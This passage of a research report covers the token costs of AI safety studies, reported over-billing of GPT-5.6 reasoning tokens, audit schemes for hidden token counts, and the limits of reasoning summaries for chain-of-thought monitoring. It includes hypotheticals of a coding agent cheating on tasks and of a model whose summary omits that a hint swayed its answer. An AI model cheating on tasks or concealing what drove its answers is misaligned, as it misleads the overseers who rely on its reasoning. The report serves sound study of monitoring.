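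That user's case was extreme, but variation in reasoning length affects ordinary cost estimates too. Suppose a pilot of 100 calls finds a mean of 4,000 reasoning tokens and a standard deviation of 6,000. The standard error of the mean is 6,000 ÷ √100 = 600, so the true mean could plausibly be between 2,800 and 5,200. At the example's original prices, the study would then cost between about $1,650 and $2,900. A pilot of 400 calls narrows that range to between about $1,970 and $2,600, and costs only $52. If a few calls are extremely long, even these ranges are too narrow.

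The pilot calls should cover many questions and every type of prompt. Sampling one easy question a hundred times gives a precise estimate for that question but not for the whole study. Hints may also shorten or lengthen the reasoning, and the example has six hinted calls for every plain one, so a pilot that ran only plain prompts could misjudge the cost of most of the calls.

Researchers also need the spread to choose an output cap, which sets the worst case for the budget. With a cap of 25,000 output tokens, the example could cost at most $13,151, almost six times the expected cost. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens, so without a lower cap a single call could cost $6.40 in output. A funder doesn't need to set aside the worst case, but should ask how the researcher would notice the study heading towards it.

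To find the share spent on hidden reasoning, researchers should divide the total reasoning cost across all calls by the total cost of those calls, instead of averaging each call's share. If one call uses 200 reasoning tokens and another uses 20,000, and each produces 300 visible tokens, reasoning makes up 40% and 99% of their output costs. Those shares average about 69%, but reasoning accounts for 97% of the combined output cost.

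### What others have measured and spent

The example's ratio of 13 reasoning tokens to one visible token is not unusual. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning tokens with answer tokens for several OpenAI models on mathematics problems, and for the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on several kinds of reasoning problem. Reasoning tokens often outnumbered answer tokens by ten to one or more. At ten to one, with a short prompt, the hidden share of the cost is about 91%. These are 2025 models on problems that benefit from long reasoning, so the ratio could be quite different for a study of casual conversation or agents.

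Sun and colleagues also cite a cost of $66,772 for one run of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in which OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens. That is about $600 per million tokens. A price list on the website ScriptByAI gives $600 as the output price of o1-pro, an older model, and only $8 for o3. The $66,772 was apparently calculated at o1-pro's rate. At $8 per million, the same tokens would cost less than $900. Because such figures go out of date quickly, a published cost is of little use for planning a study unless it comes with the token count and the price used to calculate it.

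The best evidence on how costs change over time comes from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). They combined token counts from the research group Epoch AI with archived prices from Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the tokens used in a benchmark run by the prices at the time. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a set of mock AIME mathematics exams, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs).

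Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen because the best models use so many more tokens. In their example, the price falls tenfold but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best result costs ten times as much as before.

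The cost of a run ranges from cents to thousands of dollars. In their GPQA-Diamond data, the median run cost 8 cents among the models that offered the best score for their price. Running SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars on some models. They also cite the roughly $3,000 per task that OpenAI spent to run o3 on ARC-AGI at a high setting, and $5,000 for testing GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, on very long documents.

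The rise of 3 to 18 times a year is less certain than the fall. The regressions behind it use only models that set a new record on a benchmark, which leaves seven models for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the others. The fall is also uncertain for SWE-bench Verified, where the data are compatible with no fall.

Token prices have kept falling since. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, by about 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*. In September it introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the price of their predecessors or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). But Axios also noted that newer reasoning models use far more tokens in long agent tasks, the mechanism Gundlach and colleagues describe. The cost per task did fall from $6.24 to $4.00 between two versions of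 Astra, but this single comparison over about two months doesn't show that the longer trend has ended.

Whether a study becomes cheaper or more expensive over time depends on which model it tests. Repeating the hint experiment on a model about as capable as today's should cost less every year. If the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10, the $2,284 study would cost between about $230 and $460 a year later. Tracking the most capable model may cost more. At 3 to 18 times the cost, the same design would need between about $6,900 and $41,000. The upper figure is probably too high for short exam questions, which don't become harder from one year to the next. It is more plausible for agent studies, where researchers keep giving models longer tasks.

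Much safety research needs the most capable models, because their hidden intentions would matter most. Funders planning a programme over several years therefore shouldn't assume that falling token prices will keep it affordable.

### When the token bill matters

Whether a few thousand dollars is a lot depends on what else the study costs. Salaries and grants vary too much for one typical figure, so the table below uses round numbers that readers can replace with their own. It uses an assumed cost of $2,000 a week for a researcher, including overheads, and shows the bill as a share of a small grant and a larger one. The agent row uses the 20-request task described above, with caching. The last row uses the $4.00 per task that Artificial Analysis spent on GPT-6.2 Astra.

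| Study | Token cost | Weeks of salary | Share of a $10,000 grant | Share of a $100,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,500 calls on Claude Opus 5.5, in batches | $763 | 0.4 | 8% | 1% |
| The original example | $2,284 | 1.1 | 23% | 2% |
| The same with 20,000 reasoning tokens per call | $10,684 | 5.3 | 107% | 11% |
| 17,500 agent tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 | $15,953 | 8.0 | 160% | 16% |
| 17,500 tasks at $4.00 each | $70,000 | 35.0 | 700% | 70% |

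The original example costs about as much as one week of the researcher's time, and designing, running and writing up such a study takes much longer than a week. Reading the results can easily cost more than generating them. At two minutes each, reading the 2,250 usable observations takes a person 75 hours, which costs almost $4,000 at the same salary. The researcher could have another model read them, but would have to pay for those calls too.

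Token cost is therefore seldom a good reason to turn down a question-and-answer study from a researcher who already has a salary. But for a student without a grant, $2,284 may be more than the whole research budget. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about small academic groups, and add that the problem gets worse when a study has to cover many models or several benchmarks. Running the example on five models at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices would cost $15,260.

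In agent studies, cost starts to limit what researchers can do. At $4.00 per task, copying the 17,500-call design would cost more than half a year's salary, so a researcher would do better to shrink it. Running 200 tasks in a plain and a hinted version, with three samples of each, takes 1,200 runs and costs $4,800. Many grants could cover that, but if 15% of the 600 hinted runs are usable, the study has 90 usable observations at about $53 each. A funder should check whether 90 observations are enough to answer the question before worrying about the $4,800.

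## Checking the token count on the bill

The cost estimates above assume that the provider counts tokens correctly, and sometimes it doesn't. Token inflation means that a provider reports or charges for more tokens than the model needed or generated, by error or by design. It can multiply a study's bill and distort any result that relies on token counts, such as a finding that hints make a model reason for longer. Researchers can catch some errors by keeping a log and checking the arithmetic, but they can't confirm the number of reasoning tokens, because only the provider has the text.

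### Checks a researcher can run alone

For every call, the researcher should save the complete usage object, the response ID, the exact model name, the start and finish times, the output cap, the completion status and the visible answer. OpenAI's responses can contain several blocks of reasoning, called reasoning items, and the number of these is also worth saving. The log allows four comparisons.

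| Compare | With | Sign of an error | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Reasoning tokens plus visible tokens | The total is much larger than the sum | Extra tokens in the reasoning count itself |
| Output tokens | The output cap | The total is above the cap | Any error that stays below the cap |
| Output tokens | Time taken | The model seems to have generated tokens impossibly fast | Errors smaller than the normal variation in speed |
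| Logged tokens × price | The provider's invoice | A charge without a matching call | Any error already present in the logged counts |

Comparing the output total with its parts works best when the visible answer is very short. If the model replies with one word, almost all the output should be reasoning, and a gap of a few hundred tokens is obvious. With a long answer, the researcher has to count the visible tokens using a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The counts may not match exactly. A pilot should include a few dozen calls that ask for a single word, even if the study needs essays. For Gemini models, the researcher compares the answer count with the visible answer alone.

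This comparison also assumes the provider labels the tokens correctly. In *GPT-5 on "minimal"*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user set a cap of 400 tokens and received no answer, although the response was counted as 400 reasoning tokens. The user believed OpenAI had withheld a half-written answer and counted it as reasoning. The model may instead have reasoned until it reached the cap, but a customer can't tell which happened. Researchers who report average reasoning lengths should list cut-off responses separately.

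To check the invoice, researchers can export minute-by-minute usage from OpenAI's dashboard. A user in another forum thread, *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2*, made two calls with 100 and 755 output tokens and found that the export recorded both correctly. This test is worth repeating before the main run, in a project that nobody else is using, so that every token in the export belongs to a logged call. If the price changes during the study, researchers need both rates. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra's output price fell from $15 to $12 per million tokens in the July 2026 cut that Axios reported.

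A surprisingly low bill may be the result of free tokens. In *Anyone getting underbilled for 3.6 terra?*, a customer named kevin expected to pay $13 to $14 but was charged 9 cents, although the token totals were about right. Another user noted that OpenAI gives free daily tokens to organisations that agree to share their data with it. According to *Complimentary Tokens Being Charged (Again)*, OpenAI's Responses API returns a `billing` field that lists OpenAI as the payer when a call is free. Researchers should also save this field, and should be cautious about accepting free tokens if their test questions need to stay private.

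Batch processing is cheaper but seems to make the bill harder to check. In *Token usage/billing way higher than what the API reports*, a user found more tokens on the dashboard than in the batch output files. OpenAI's support team said retries and "overhead tokens" might explain the difference, but the dashboard showed no retries. The discrepancy disappeared when the user switched from batches to background requests. In *Batch API charged $212 for gpt-5.4-pro with zero completed results*, another customer reported submitting several batches to GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026 and getting no completed results. The usage field showed zero output tokens, but the cost export listed $185.99 for output. OpenAI may have charged for reasoning that the model did before the customer cancelled the jobs, but the customer had no token count to check this against. A researcher should check one small batch against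 the bill before submitting thousands of calls.

### The GPT-5.6 reports of July 2026

In July 2026, customers used these comparisons to find what looks like a serious fault in OpenAI's accounting. They described it in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on the developer forum. The figures below are their own measurements.

A user called Ben_B runs ChessBench, a site where language models play chess against each other. Each request asks for one move, so the visible answer is about four tokens long. On 11 July, GPT-5.6 Terra answered "d1d4". OpenAI reported 21,064 reasoning tokens for this move but 466,818 output tokens, even though Ben_B had set a cap of 128,000. At $15 per million tokens, the move cost $7.00, while the reported reasoning tokens and the visible answer would together have cost 32 cents.

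Ben_B noticed that the excess grew with the number of reasoning items. Earlier models usually returned all their reasoning as one item, but GPT-5.6 split it into items of about 512 tokens. It looked as though OpenAI's counter added the entire reasoning total so far whenever an item ended, and then added the correct total once the answer was complete:

> reported output = visible tokens + reasoning tokens + sum of the running totals

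A second user tried this on GPT-5.6 Luna and got a response with 3,624 reasoning tokens, seven reasoning items and a 4-token answer. If the items are equally long, the running total is about 518 tokens after one item, 1,035 after two, and so on up to 3,624. The seven running totals add up to 3,624 × (7 + 1) ÷ 2 = 14,496, so the formula gives:

> 4 + 3,624 + 14,496 = 18,124

OpenAI reported exactly 18,124 output tokens. The correct total would have been 3,628, about a fifth as many.

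This match is better evidence than a fit to old data, because Ben_B had posted the formula, except for the tiny term for the visible answer, before the second user ran the test. But the perfect match is partly luck. The formula's median error across Ben_B's 710 calls to GPT-5.6 models was 2.6%, and a later version that Ben_B called exact misses the Luna run by 160 tokens. The formula describes the pattern closely, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen the code that produces the pattern.

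The simplest test in the thread, which needs no formula, came from another user on 20 July. The user sent a request with 93 input tokens to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same prices, and capped both at 4,096 output tokens. Both models reached the cap without giving an answer, and OpenAI reported 4,096 reasoning tokens for each. However, it billed the GPT-5.5 call for 4,096 output tokens and the Sol call for 18,586, so the Sol call cost $0.558 instead of $0.123, about four and a half times as much.

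The invoice included the inflated totals. Ben_B multiplied the output tokens of all the GPT-5.6 calls by the list prices and got $112.437 for Sol and $207.855 for Terra, matching the dashboard to a tenth of a cent. By Ben_B's calculation, about $284 of the $320 charged for two days of chess was excess.

The error grows faster than the reasoning, because longer reasoning means both more items and larger running totals. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a customer reported paying about $250 for one mathematics question. The reasoning had stopped at the cap of 128,000 tokens, but OpenAI charged for 16 million. If the reasoning came in items of 512 tokens, there were 250 items, and their running totals add up to 128,000 × 251 ÷ 2, or about 16.1 million. So the chess formula also accounts for a bill more than thirty times as large as the worst one Ben_B saw.

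OpenAI may really have generated the extra tokens, for example by running several lines of reasoning at once and keeping one. Ben_B's timings make this less likely. The worst call took 226 seconds, so generating 466,818 tokens would have required roughly 2,000 tokens per second. If the reasoning counts are right instead, Ben_B's GPT-5.6 calls all ran at about 60 to 92 tokens per second. Parallel reasoning could reach the higher speed, so the timings alone don't settle the question. But there is no obvious reason why its total would follow the running sums so closely, and according to OpenAI's guide, the cap covers all the tokens a model generates.

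Ben_B's claims about older models are weaker, because the stated ratios don't match the token totals in the same table. Ben_B argued that OpenAI had also been charging double for o1, o3-mini and GPT-5.4 nano, which is what the formula predicts for a response with a single reasoning item. As a control, Ben_B offered o4-mini, which was supposedly billed at 1.01 times the correct count in May 2026. But the table shows 12.05 million tokens on the bill and 9.16 million by Ben_B's count, a ratio of 1.32. For o1, the totals give 2.32 instead of the stated 2.01. Perhaps the stated ratios are medians over individual calls, while the bill includes calls that Ben_B hadn't stored.

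According to Ben_B, OpenAI's o3 apparently went from no inflated calls to only inflated calls within four minutes on 29 May, with the same code and the same kind of request. If errors can start this suddenly, an error-free pilot doesn't rule out errors in the full study. A script should compare output tokens with the sum of reasoning and visible tokens after every call, and stop the run if the gap exceeds a set limit.

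An OpenAI staff member thanked the users, asked for response IDs and timestamps, and escalated the reports to a specialised support team. OpenAI had not confirmed a cause in the thread as of 3 August, the date of a saved copy. The customer with the $250 question reported that OpenAI had closed their support tickets, and there was no mention of a refund in that thread as of 26 August. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an explanation, a fix or a refund for the inflated output counts since then.

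OpenAI handled another GPT-5.6 billing error much better. A customer had sent a prompt of 4,583 tokens and found that OpenAI had counted 3,945 of them as read from the cache and 4,580 as newly written to it, which adds up to almost twice the prompt. A reply in the thread *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing* confirmed a bug, said that it was fixed and promised refunds. Not all the errors favour OpenAI. In November 2026 the company admitted that it had undercounted usage for most subscribers to its GPT-6.2 models, and it didn't charge them for the difference, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. None of this looks like a plan to overcharge, since a company that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to return a reasoning count that lets its customers calculate the excess.

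An honest mistake can cost a researcher just as much. The hint study from the previous section, with 17,500 calls of 4,000 reasoning tokens each, used Sol's July prices of $5 and $30. With eight reasoning items per call, the formula would turn 4,300 output tokens into 22,300, and the study would cost about $11,700 instead of $2,284. The mistake could also distort the results. If a hint doubled the model's reasoning from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, a researcher using the output totals would think it had more than tripled. Studies of reasoning length should therefore use the reasoning count, not the output total.

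Users could detect the inflated totals only because the reasoning counts were apparently correct. If the same fault had also affected the reasoning count, the output total would have equalled the sum of its parts. Users could still have caught the worst calls by checking the cap and response times, but not a modest excess. Ben_B's calls varied in speed by about half, from 60 to 92 tokens per second, so a reasoning count that was 20% too high would have looked normal. Outsiders cannot rule out an error of that size from the usage fields.

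### Three designs for an outside audit

Computer scientists have proposed ways for an independent auditor to check token counts without reading the hidden text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inflated counts from a related problem, in which a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model. The distinction comes from the same group's earlier work on services that hide their operations. Substitution would be worse for a safety study than overcharging, because the results would describe the wrong model, but an audit of token counts isn't designed to detect it.

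CoIn, the framework by Sun and colleagues, has the provider commit to a fixed set of reasoning tokens and then reveal a few of them. It works like this:

1. The provider divides the raw trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The two embeddings together form the token's fingerprint.
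2. The provider puts each fingerprint through a hash function, which turns it into a short code that changes completely if the input changes. It then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains. The auditor receives this last code, known as the root.
3. A customer who doubts a bill selects some of the blocks at random, 30% by default. For a tenth of the tokens in each, the provider hands over the fingerprints and the neighbouring codes needed to recalculate the root. If the auditor gets the same root, those tokens belong to the set that the provider committed to.
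4. The auditor also runs two small neural networks on the embeddings. One scores whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores whether the block is relevant to the answer. This is meant to expose a provider that pads the trace with filler before committing to it.
5. If the scores are too low, the auditor samples more blocks. If the response still hasn't passed when no blocks are left, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer can demand to see the original reasoning.

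Sun and colleagues tested CoIn by adding several kinds of fake tokens to reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. When there were three fake tokens for every real one, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the inflated responses on average. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1%. The researchers argue that providers have less incentive to inflate counts by small amounts, but an extra 10% on every bill would still earn a large provider a lot of money.

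CoIn's networks also misjudge some genuine samples. The one that compares blocks with the answer recognised only 87.9% of them, and the one that compares tokens with their block recognised 82.9%. One reason is that real reasoning contains dead ends. When Sun and colleagues gave the first network's mistakes to a large language model, it also misjudged 36.7% of the real blocks among them. CoIn needs the provider's cooperation, so a researcher who suspects an error can't run it alone.

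PALACE, a method from Wang and colleagues, instead predicts how many reasoning tokens a response should have needed. The provider releases a set of prompts, raw traces and answers from its own model. The auditor uses these to train a small language model that reads a prompt and an answer and estimates the length of the reasoning between them. Separate add-on modules specialise in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine, and a small classifier picks the right one for each prompt. The auditor then compares the estimate with the provider's count and flags the response if they differ too much. Many flagged responses, or a large gap between the totals, would suggest that the provider is inflating its counts.

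This requires less from the provider during an audit, since the customer already has the prompt and the answer. But reasoning length is hard to predict. In the example that Wang and colleagues highlight, 63.81% of PALACE's estimates were within 33% of the true count, and no competing method reached 50%. Even if the provider reported every count honestly, more than a third of the estimates would therefore be off by more than 33%. PALACE is better suited to totals over many calls, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. A researcher also couldn't easily replace the provider's data with traces from an open-weight model, because two models may reason for very different lengths before giving the same answer.

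Even a customer who can read the reasoning may not be able to verify the token count. A tokenizer might treat "unbelievable" as one token or split it into "un", "believ" and "able", and the text looks the same either way, so a provider could report three tokens when the model generated one. In a 2025 paper on auditing pay-per-token services, Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez proposed a statistical test for this kind of misreporting, which Hoque and colleagues describe and evaluate. The test is relevant to researchers who rent an open-weight model by the token.

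For each response, the auditor estimates the expected number of tokens from the text and subtracts it from the provider's count. A positive difference, Z, means that the provider reported more than expected. The auditor keeps a running score, M, which starts at 1 and changes with every response:

> new M = old M × (1 + λ × Z)

The number λ sets how strongly each difference counts. If the provider is honest, the expected value of M doesn't rise, which makes M closely related to what mathematicians call a martingale. M behaves like a gambler's money. If the bets are fair or worse, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. The auditor therefore flags the provider when M exceeds 20, and will wrongly accuse an honest one no more than 5% of the time, provided that the estimates aren't systematically too low. If λ is 0.01 and the provider reports 10 tokens too many every time,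 M grows by 10% per response and passes 20 after 32 responses. Because the test accumulates evidence, it can detect steady over-reporting that would be invisible in a single response, but it isn't designed to judge one suspicious bill.

### Why a dishonest count can still pass

Hoque and colleagues acted as a provider that wants to overcharge and knows how the audit works. They got reasoning counts inflated by an average of 1,469% past CoIn, which would turn a $100 charge for reasoning into about $1,569. Supplying misleading training data let them raise PALACE's estimates by an average of 247%. Against the martingale test, where the customer can see the full reasoning text, they inflated the total by 50.85% over 1,000 responses without detection.

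All three audits rely on evidence from the provider being audited, and none of them observes the model generating tokens. CoIn's root shows that the provider hasn't changed the trace since committing to it, but not that the model wrote it. PALACE can show that a count is plausible for a given answer, but many other counts would be plausible too. The martingale test combines evidence from a series of responses, so the total can look acceptable even if some individual counts are wrong. A provider that knows the method in advance can also test its evidence privately and submit only what passes.

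The 1,469% figure comes from an experiment in which nearly all the traces had between two and seven blocks of 256 tokens, or roughly 500 to 1,800 tokens. Hoque and colleagues found that shorter traces generally allowed proportionally more inflation, so a study that averages 4,000 reasoning tokens might be harder to overcharge by the same factor. The 247% figure measures how far the auditor's estimate moved, and assumes the provider could raise its count by the same amount without looking any more suspicious.

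Auditors can also make cheating harder. If CoIn's auditor chooses its scoring network only after the provider has committed to a trace, the share of fabricated blocks that pass falls from 73% to at most 28%. PALACE's auditor could use training data that someone else has verified, although the provider would still write the answers that the estimates depend on. These changes would deter a careless cheat, but auditors still couldn't tell where the tokens came from.

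None of these results is evidence that any provider cheats. Hoque and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider with public datasets and a single graphics processor, and did not examine any real bills. They showed that a provider could pass these audits while overcharging, so a pass is weak evidence of honesty.

### Remedies that don't rely on the provider's word

Stronger evidence would have to come from the computation itself. Hoque and colleagues discuss three ways to get such evidence but haven't built any of them.

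The most practical check may be a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The simplest version would count the tokens in each response and sign a receipt. The same visible text can have several possible token counts, but the receipt would refer to one particular sequence of tokens. This wouldn't be enough for hidden reasoning, because a provider could feed padding into the counter and get a valid receipt for it. To prevent that, the model itself would have to run under the same protection, so that the receipt covers how the tokens were generated as well as how many there were. Customers would then have to trust the hardware maker, which is still an improvement because that company doesn't earn more when a model reasons for longer.

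With a cryptographic proof, the provider would show that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model's weights or the reasoning. This would give customers the strongest guarantee and require the least trust. But the provider would have to prove a huge amount of computation for every response, and more for a long chain of thought. Hoque and colleagues list the overhead of such methods at scale as an open problem. For a frontier model that generates tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer, this approach seems the furthest of the three from practical use.

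In third-party re-execution, an independent auditor would rerun some of the customers' prompts and compare the token counts. The auditor would need the model's weights or supervised access to the provider's computers, because calls through the ordinary API would go through the same counter. A model's reasoning length varies between runs of the same prompt, so the auditor would usually have to compare averages. The earlier pilot example had a mean of 4,000 reasoning tokens and a standard deviation of 6,000. With those figures, the difference between the averages of 400 billed calls and 400 reruns has a standard error of about 424 tokens, so an overcharge of 20% could be mistaken for chance variation. Comparing 10,000 billed calls with 10,000 reruns would lower that threshold to about 4%. At 13 cents per call, the reruns would cost around $1,300, which a provider could easily afford once a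 year. Using the same prompts in both samples would reduce the number of calls needed.

Even a perfect token count wouldn't show that the reasoning was necessary. If a provider trains its model to think for 8,000 tokens where 4,000 would do, the bill is accurate, but the customer still pays for 4,000 unnecessary tokens. Hoque and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis because they regard it as a question of efficiency, not honesty.

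A single researcher can't impose these remedies, but large customers and public funders could ask for them when negotiating contracts. Re-execution seems the best place to start, since it needs no new hardware or mathematics and would catch honest mistakes too. In the meantime, a funder can require grantees to keep the log described above and to stop a run when its totals no longer add up. Researchers who obtain trace access could also count a sample of the tokens themselves. The provider would still supply the text, but a person reading it would have a good chance of noticing thousands of tokens of filler.

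## What reasoning summaries keep and lose

Even when the token count is right, the text that comes with it is a summary, which a second model writes from the raw trace. Anthropic states that this summariser is a different model from the one the customer chose, and that the reasoning model never receives the summary. It also claims that summarising preserves the key ideas of the reasoning, but customers can't check this because they see neither the raw trace nor the summariser's instructions.

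A summary leaves out most of the trace, so the summariser's instructions affect what it keeps. A summariser told to describe how the model solved the problem will probably drop a passing remark about the user, while one told to report anything surprising might keep it. Choosing well is difficult even with the full text. Picking the sentences for a summary is one of the nine tasks in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, a post about interpreting reasoning traces.

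Providers can also change how they summarise, as Anthropic did when it went from summarising only the longest traces to summarising all of them. Users may have to guess when this happens. In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a commenter suspected a change because Anthropic's system cards (the reports published with its models) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had dropped the wording about overlong traces. Anyone comparing text from older and newer Claude models could have mistaken the new practice for a change in how the model reasons.

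A study of summaries therefore measures the reasoning model and the summariser together. If one model's summaries mention safety rules twice as often as another's, the models may reason differently, or their summarisers may have different instructions. The style of the text doesn't show which, because a summary can look like raw scratch work. In an example in Anthropic's documentation, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary is a terse column of equations.

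A separate summariser lets a developer clean up what customers read without training the reasoning itself, which OpenAI wants to avoid. But customers can't tell whether a harmless-looking summary reflects harmless reasoning or only the summariser's editing.

### Four levels of access

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four access tiers by how close a researcher gets to the model's computation. They also set out what evidence different claims about reasoning require. The last two columns of the table apply those requirements to each tier.

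| Tier | What the researcher has | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | The model's activations and the causal pathways through them | Whether the model represents something internally, and whether changing that representation changes the answer | Whether a monitor would notice the behaviour |
| II. Raw trace | The reasoning tokens as generated | What the model wrote while reasoning, and how well a monitor does with the full text | Whether the text reflects the computation |
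| III. Processed trace | A summary or filtered version | What the summary contains, and how well a monitor does with summaries | Whether something absent from the summary was also absent from the raw trace |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The account in the final answer or a report | What the model tells its users | What it wrote while reasoning |

Most outside research on closed models' reasoning has to use tiers III and IV. Each step down the table can lose information or add distortions. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor would need in order to judge how confident the model was. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

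Under their strict definition, a reasoning step is faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the answer. A customer therefore can't establish that a closed model's reasoning is faithful, even with trace access. That access moves the researcher up to tier II but not to tier I. Behavioural tests, such as adding hints to questions, can still show that a trace left out something that affected the answer.

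Access to the raw trace doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work. Li and colleagues used a jury of three OpenAI models to label the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B's analyses of 59 security problems as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the raw trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It agreed with the human label 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Li and colleagues tested only tiers I and II and left provider summaries to future work, so their warnings about summaries are plausible but untested.

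### Comparisons with the raw trace

Researchers can measure how useful a summary is by having a second model predict whether an answer is correct without the summary, with it, and with the raw trace. Algaba and colleagues (2026) ran an evaluation of this kind, which Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) describe briefly in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. How much the summaries and traces helped changed substantially with whether the second model could see the prompt and how capable it was.

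A reader who sees the question can guess from its difficulty whether the model got it right, so the summary has less to add. A strong reader may solve the question without help, but may also get more out of the text than a weak one. No single figure therefore describes how much useful information a summary keeps, and a paper that reports one should name the reader and state what else the reader saw.

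Yeadon and colleagues' own experiment shows how a reader can catch more errors without getting better at checking the reasoning. Eight monitor models looked for errors in 237 physics solutions. When a solution had reached a wrong answer, telling the monitors the right one raised the share of errors they caught by about 30 percentage points. When the answer was right but the reasoning was faulty, there was no sign of improvement, though only 24 solutions were of this kind. The solutions were numbered workings that models wrote on request, so they belong in tier IV even though they look like a chain of thought, as does any explanation a researcher gets by asking a closed model to show its steps.

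A test of summaries should include a monitor that sees only the final answer. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, a monitor with the raw trace correctly identified whether a misleading expert opinion had changed the model's answer in all 22 cases. A simple rule that looked only at the final answer would have done equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the trace helped.

The most direct comparison, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), found that Claude's raw traces were about five times as long as their summaries. Some summaries also distorted the reasoning, for example by turning a hedged recollection into a definite value. These cases were selected for inspection, so they show that such distortions happen but not how often. Developers have both texts and could measure the rate by, for instance, counting how many raw traces mention a hint and how many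 of the matching summaries still do.

### Summaries that never arrive

Sometimes the provider charges for the reasoning and returns an empty summary. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a user requested detailed summaries from o3 in July 2025 and received none in more than 90% of cases. In the response the user posted, o3 had used 512 reasoning tokens before calling a tool. Another user got summaries about a quarter of the time. A third noticed that summaries usually appeared before text answers but were often missing before tool calls.

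OpenAI attributed the empty summaries to a change in the model's behaviour. It had seen more of them in long conversations, especially when the model called tools before its final answer. OpenAI said it had rolled the change back, but two users replied that the problem persisted, and one of them saw it with GPT-5 too. Another developer had already filled the gaps with "fake" reasoning from a language model so that the app had something to display. A researcher who collects summaries through someone else's app should check whether it fills gaps this way.

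Reasoning summaries are still sometimes empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, tested OpenAI models under three prompt settings. The models used about 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, but the summary was empty in 50% of cases under the first setting, 20% under the second and 7% under the third. The study evaluated only the final answers. An analysis of the available summaries would have compared half the cases in the first setting with nearly all the cases in the third.

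Anthropic's responses can lack readable reasoning for several reasons. If Claude skips reasoning on a simple request, the response has no thinking block. If Anthropic withholds part of the reasoning on safety grounds, it sends a separate `redacted_thinking` block with encrypted content. A script that collects only ordinary `thinking` blocks will miss these, although they may mark the passages a safety researcher is looking for. Researchers should therefore log which block types each call returns. As with Gemini, the reasoning token count then shows whether a summary is missing or there was no reasoning to summarise.

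Discarding responses without summaries can distort even results that don't depend on summaries. Suppose a coding agent cheats on 30% of 400 long tasks and 10% of 600 short ones, and the cheating is visible in the code. Its overall cheating rate is 18%. If summaries arrive for a quarter of the long tasks and 90% of the short ones, the researcher keeps 640 tasks, of which about 84 involve cheating, so the rate appears to be 13%. The researcher should calculate the cheating rate from all 1,000 tasks and use the smaller sample only for questions about the summaries.

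Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, found a similar selection effect in open-weight models, whose traces they could see. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on a set of graduate science questions were still unfinished. Accuracy across all runs rose with the amount of reasoning allowed, but accuracy among the unfinished runs stayed flat or fluctuated, because the set of questions they covered kept changing.

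When Carlon and colleagues couldn't reconstruct a trace for one of their comparisons, they counted its outcome first as correct and then as incorrect, and reported both results. The same method works for empty summaries. In the hint study from the cost example, the hint changed the answer in 2,250 responses. Suppose 450 of these have empty summaries, and 720 of the other 1,800 summaries, or 40%, mention the hint. If none of the 450 would have mentioned the hint, the rate across all 2,250 responses is 32%, and if all of them would have, it is 52%. The researcher can report this range without assuming anything about why the summaries are empty.

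### A hint that the summary leaves out

The range of 32% to 52% accounts for missing summaries, but the 1,800 that arrived can also misrepresent the raw traces. Suppose the model answers C to a plain exam question. The researcher then adds a note that a professor favours B, and the model answers B. In 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the model works through all the options, gets stuck, and writes one sentence of about 20 tokens saying it will go with the professor. The summariser reduces the trace to 800 tokens, describes the work on each option, and leaves out the sentence about the professor.

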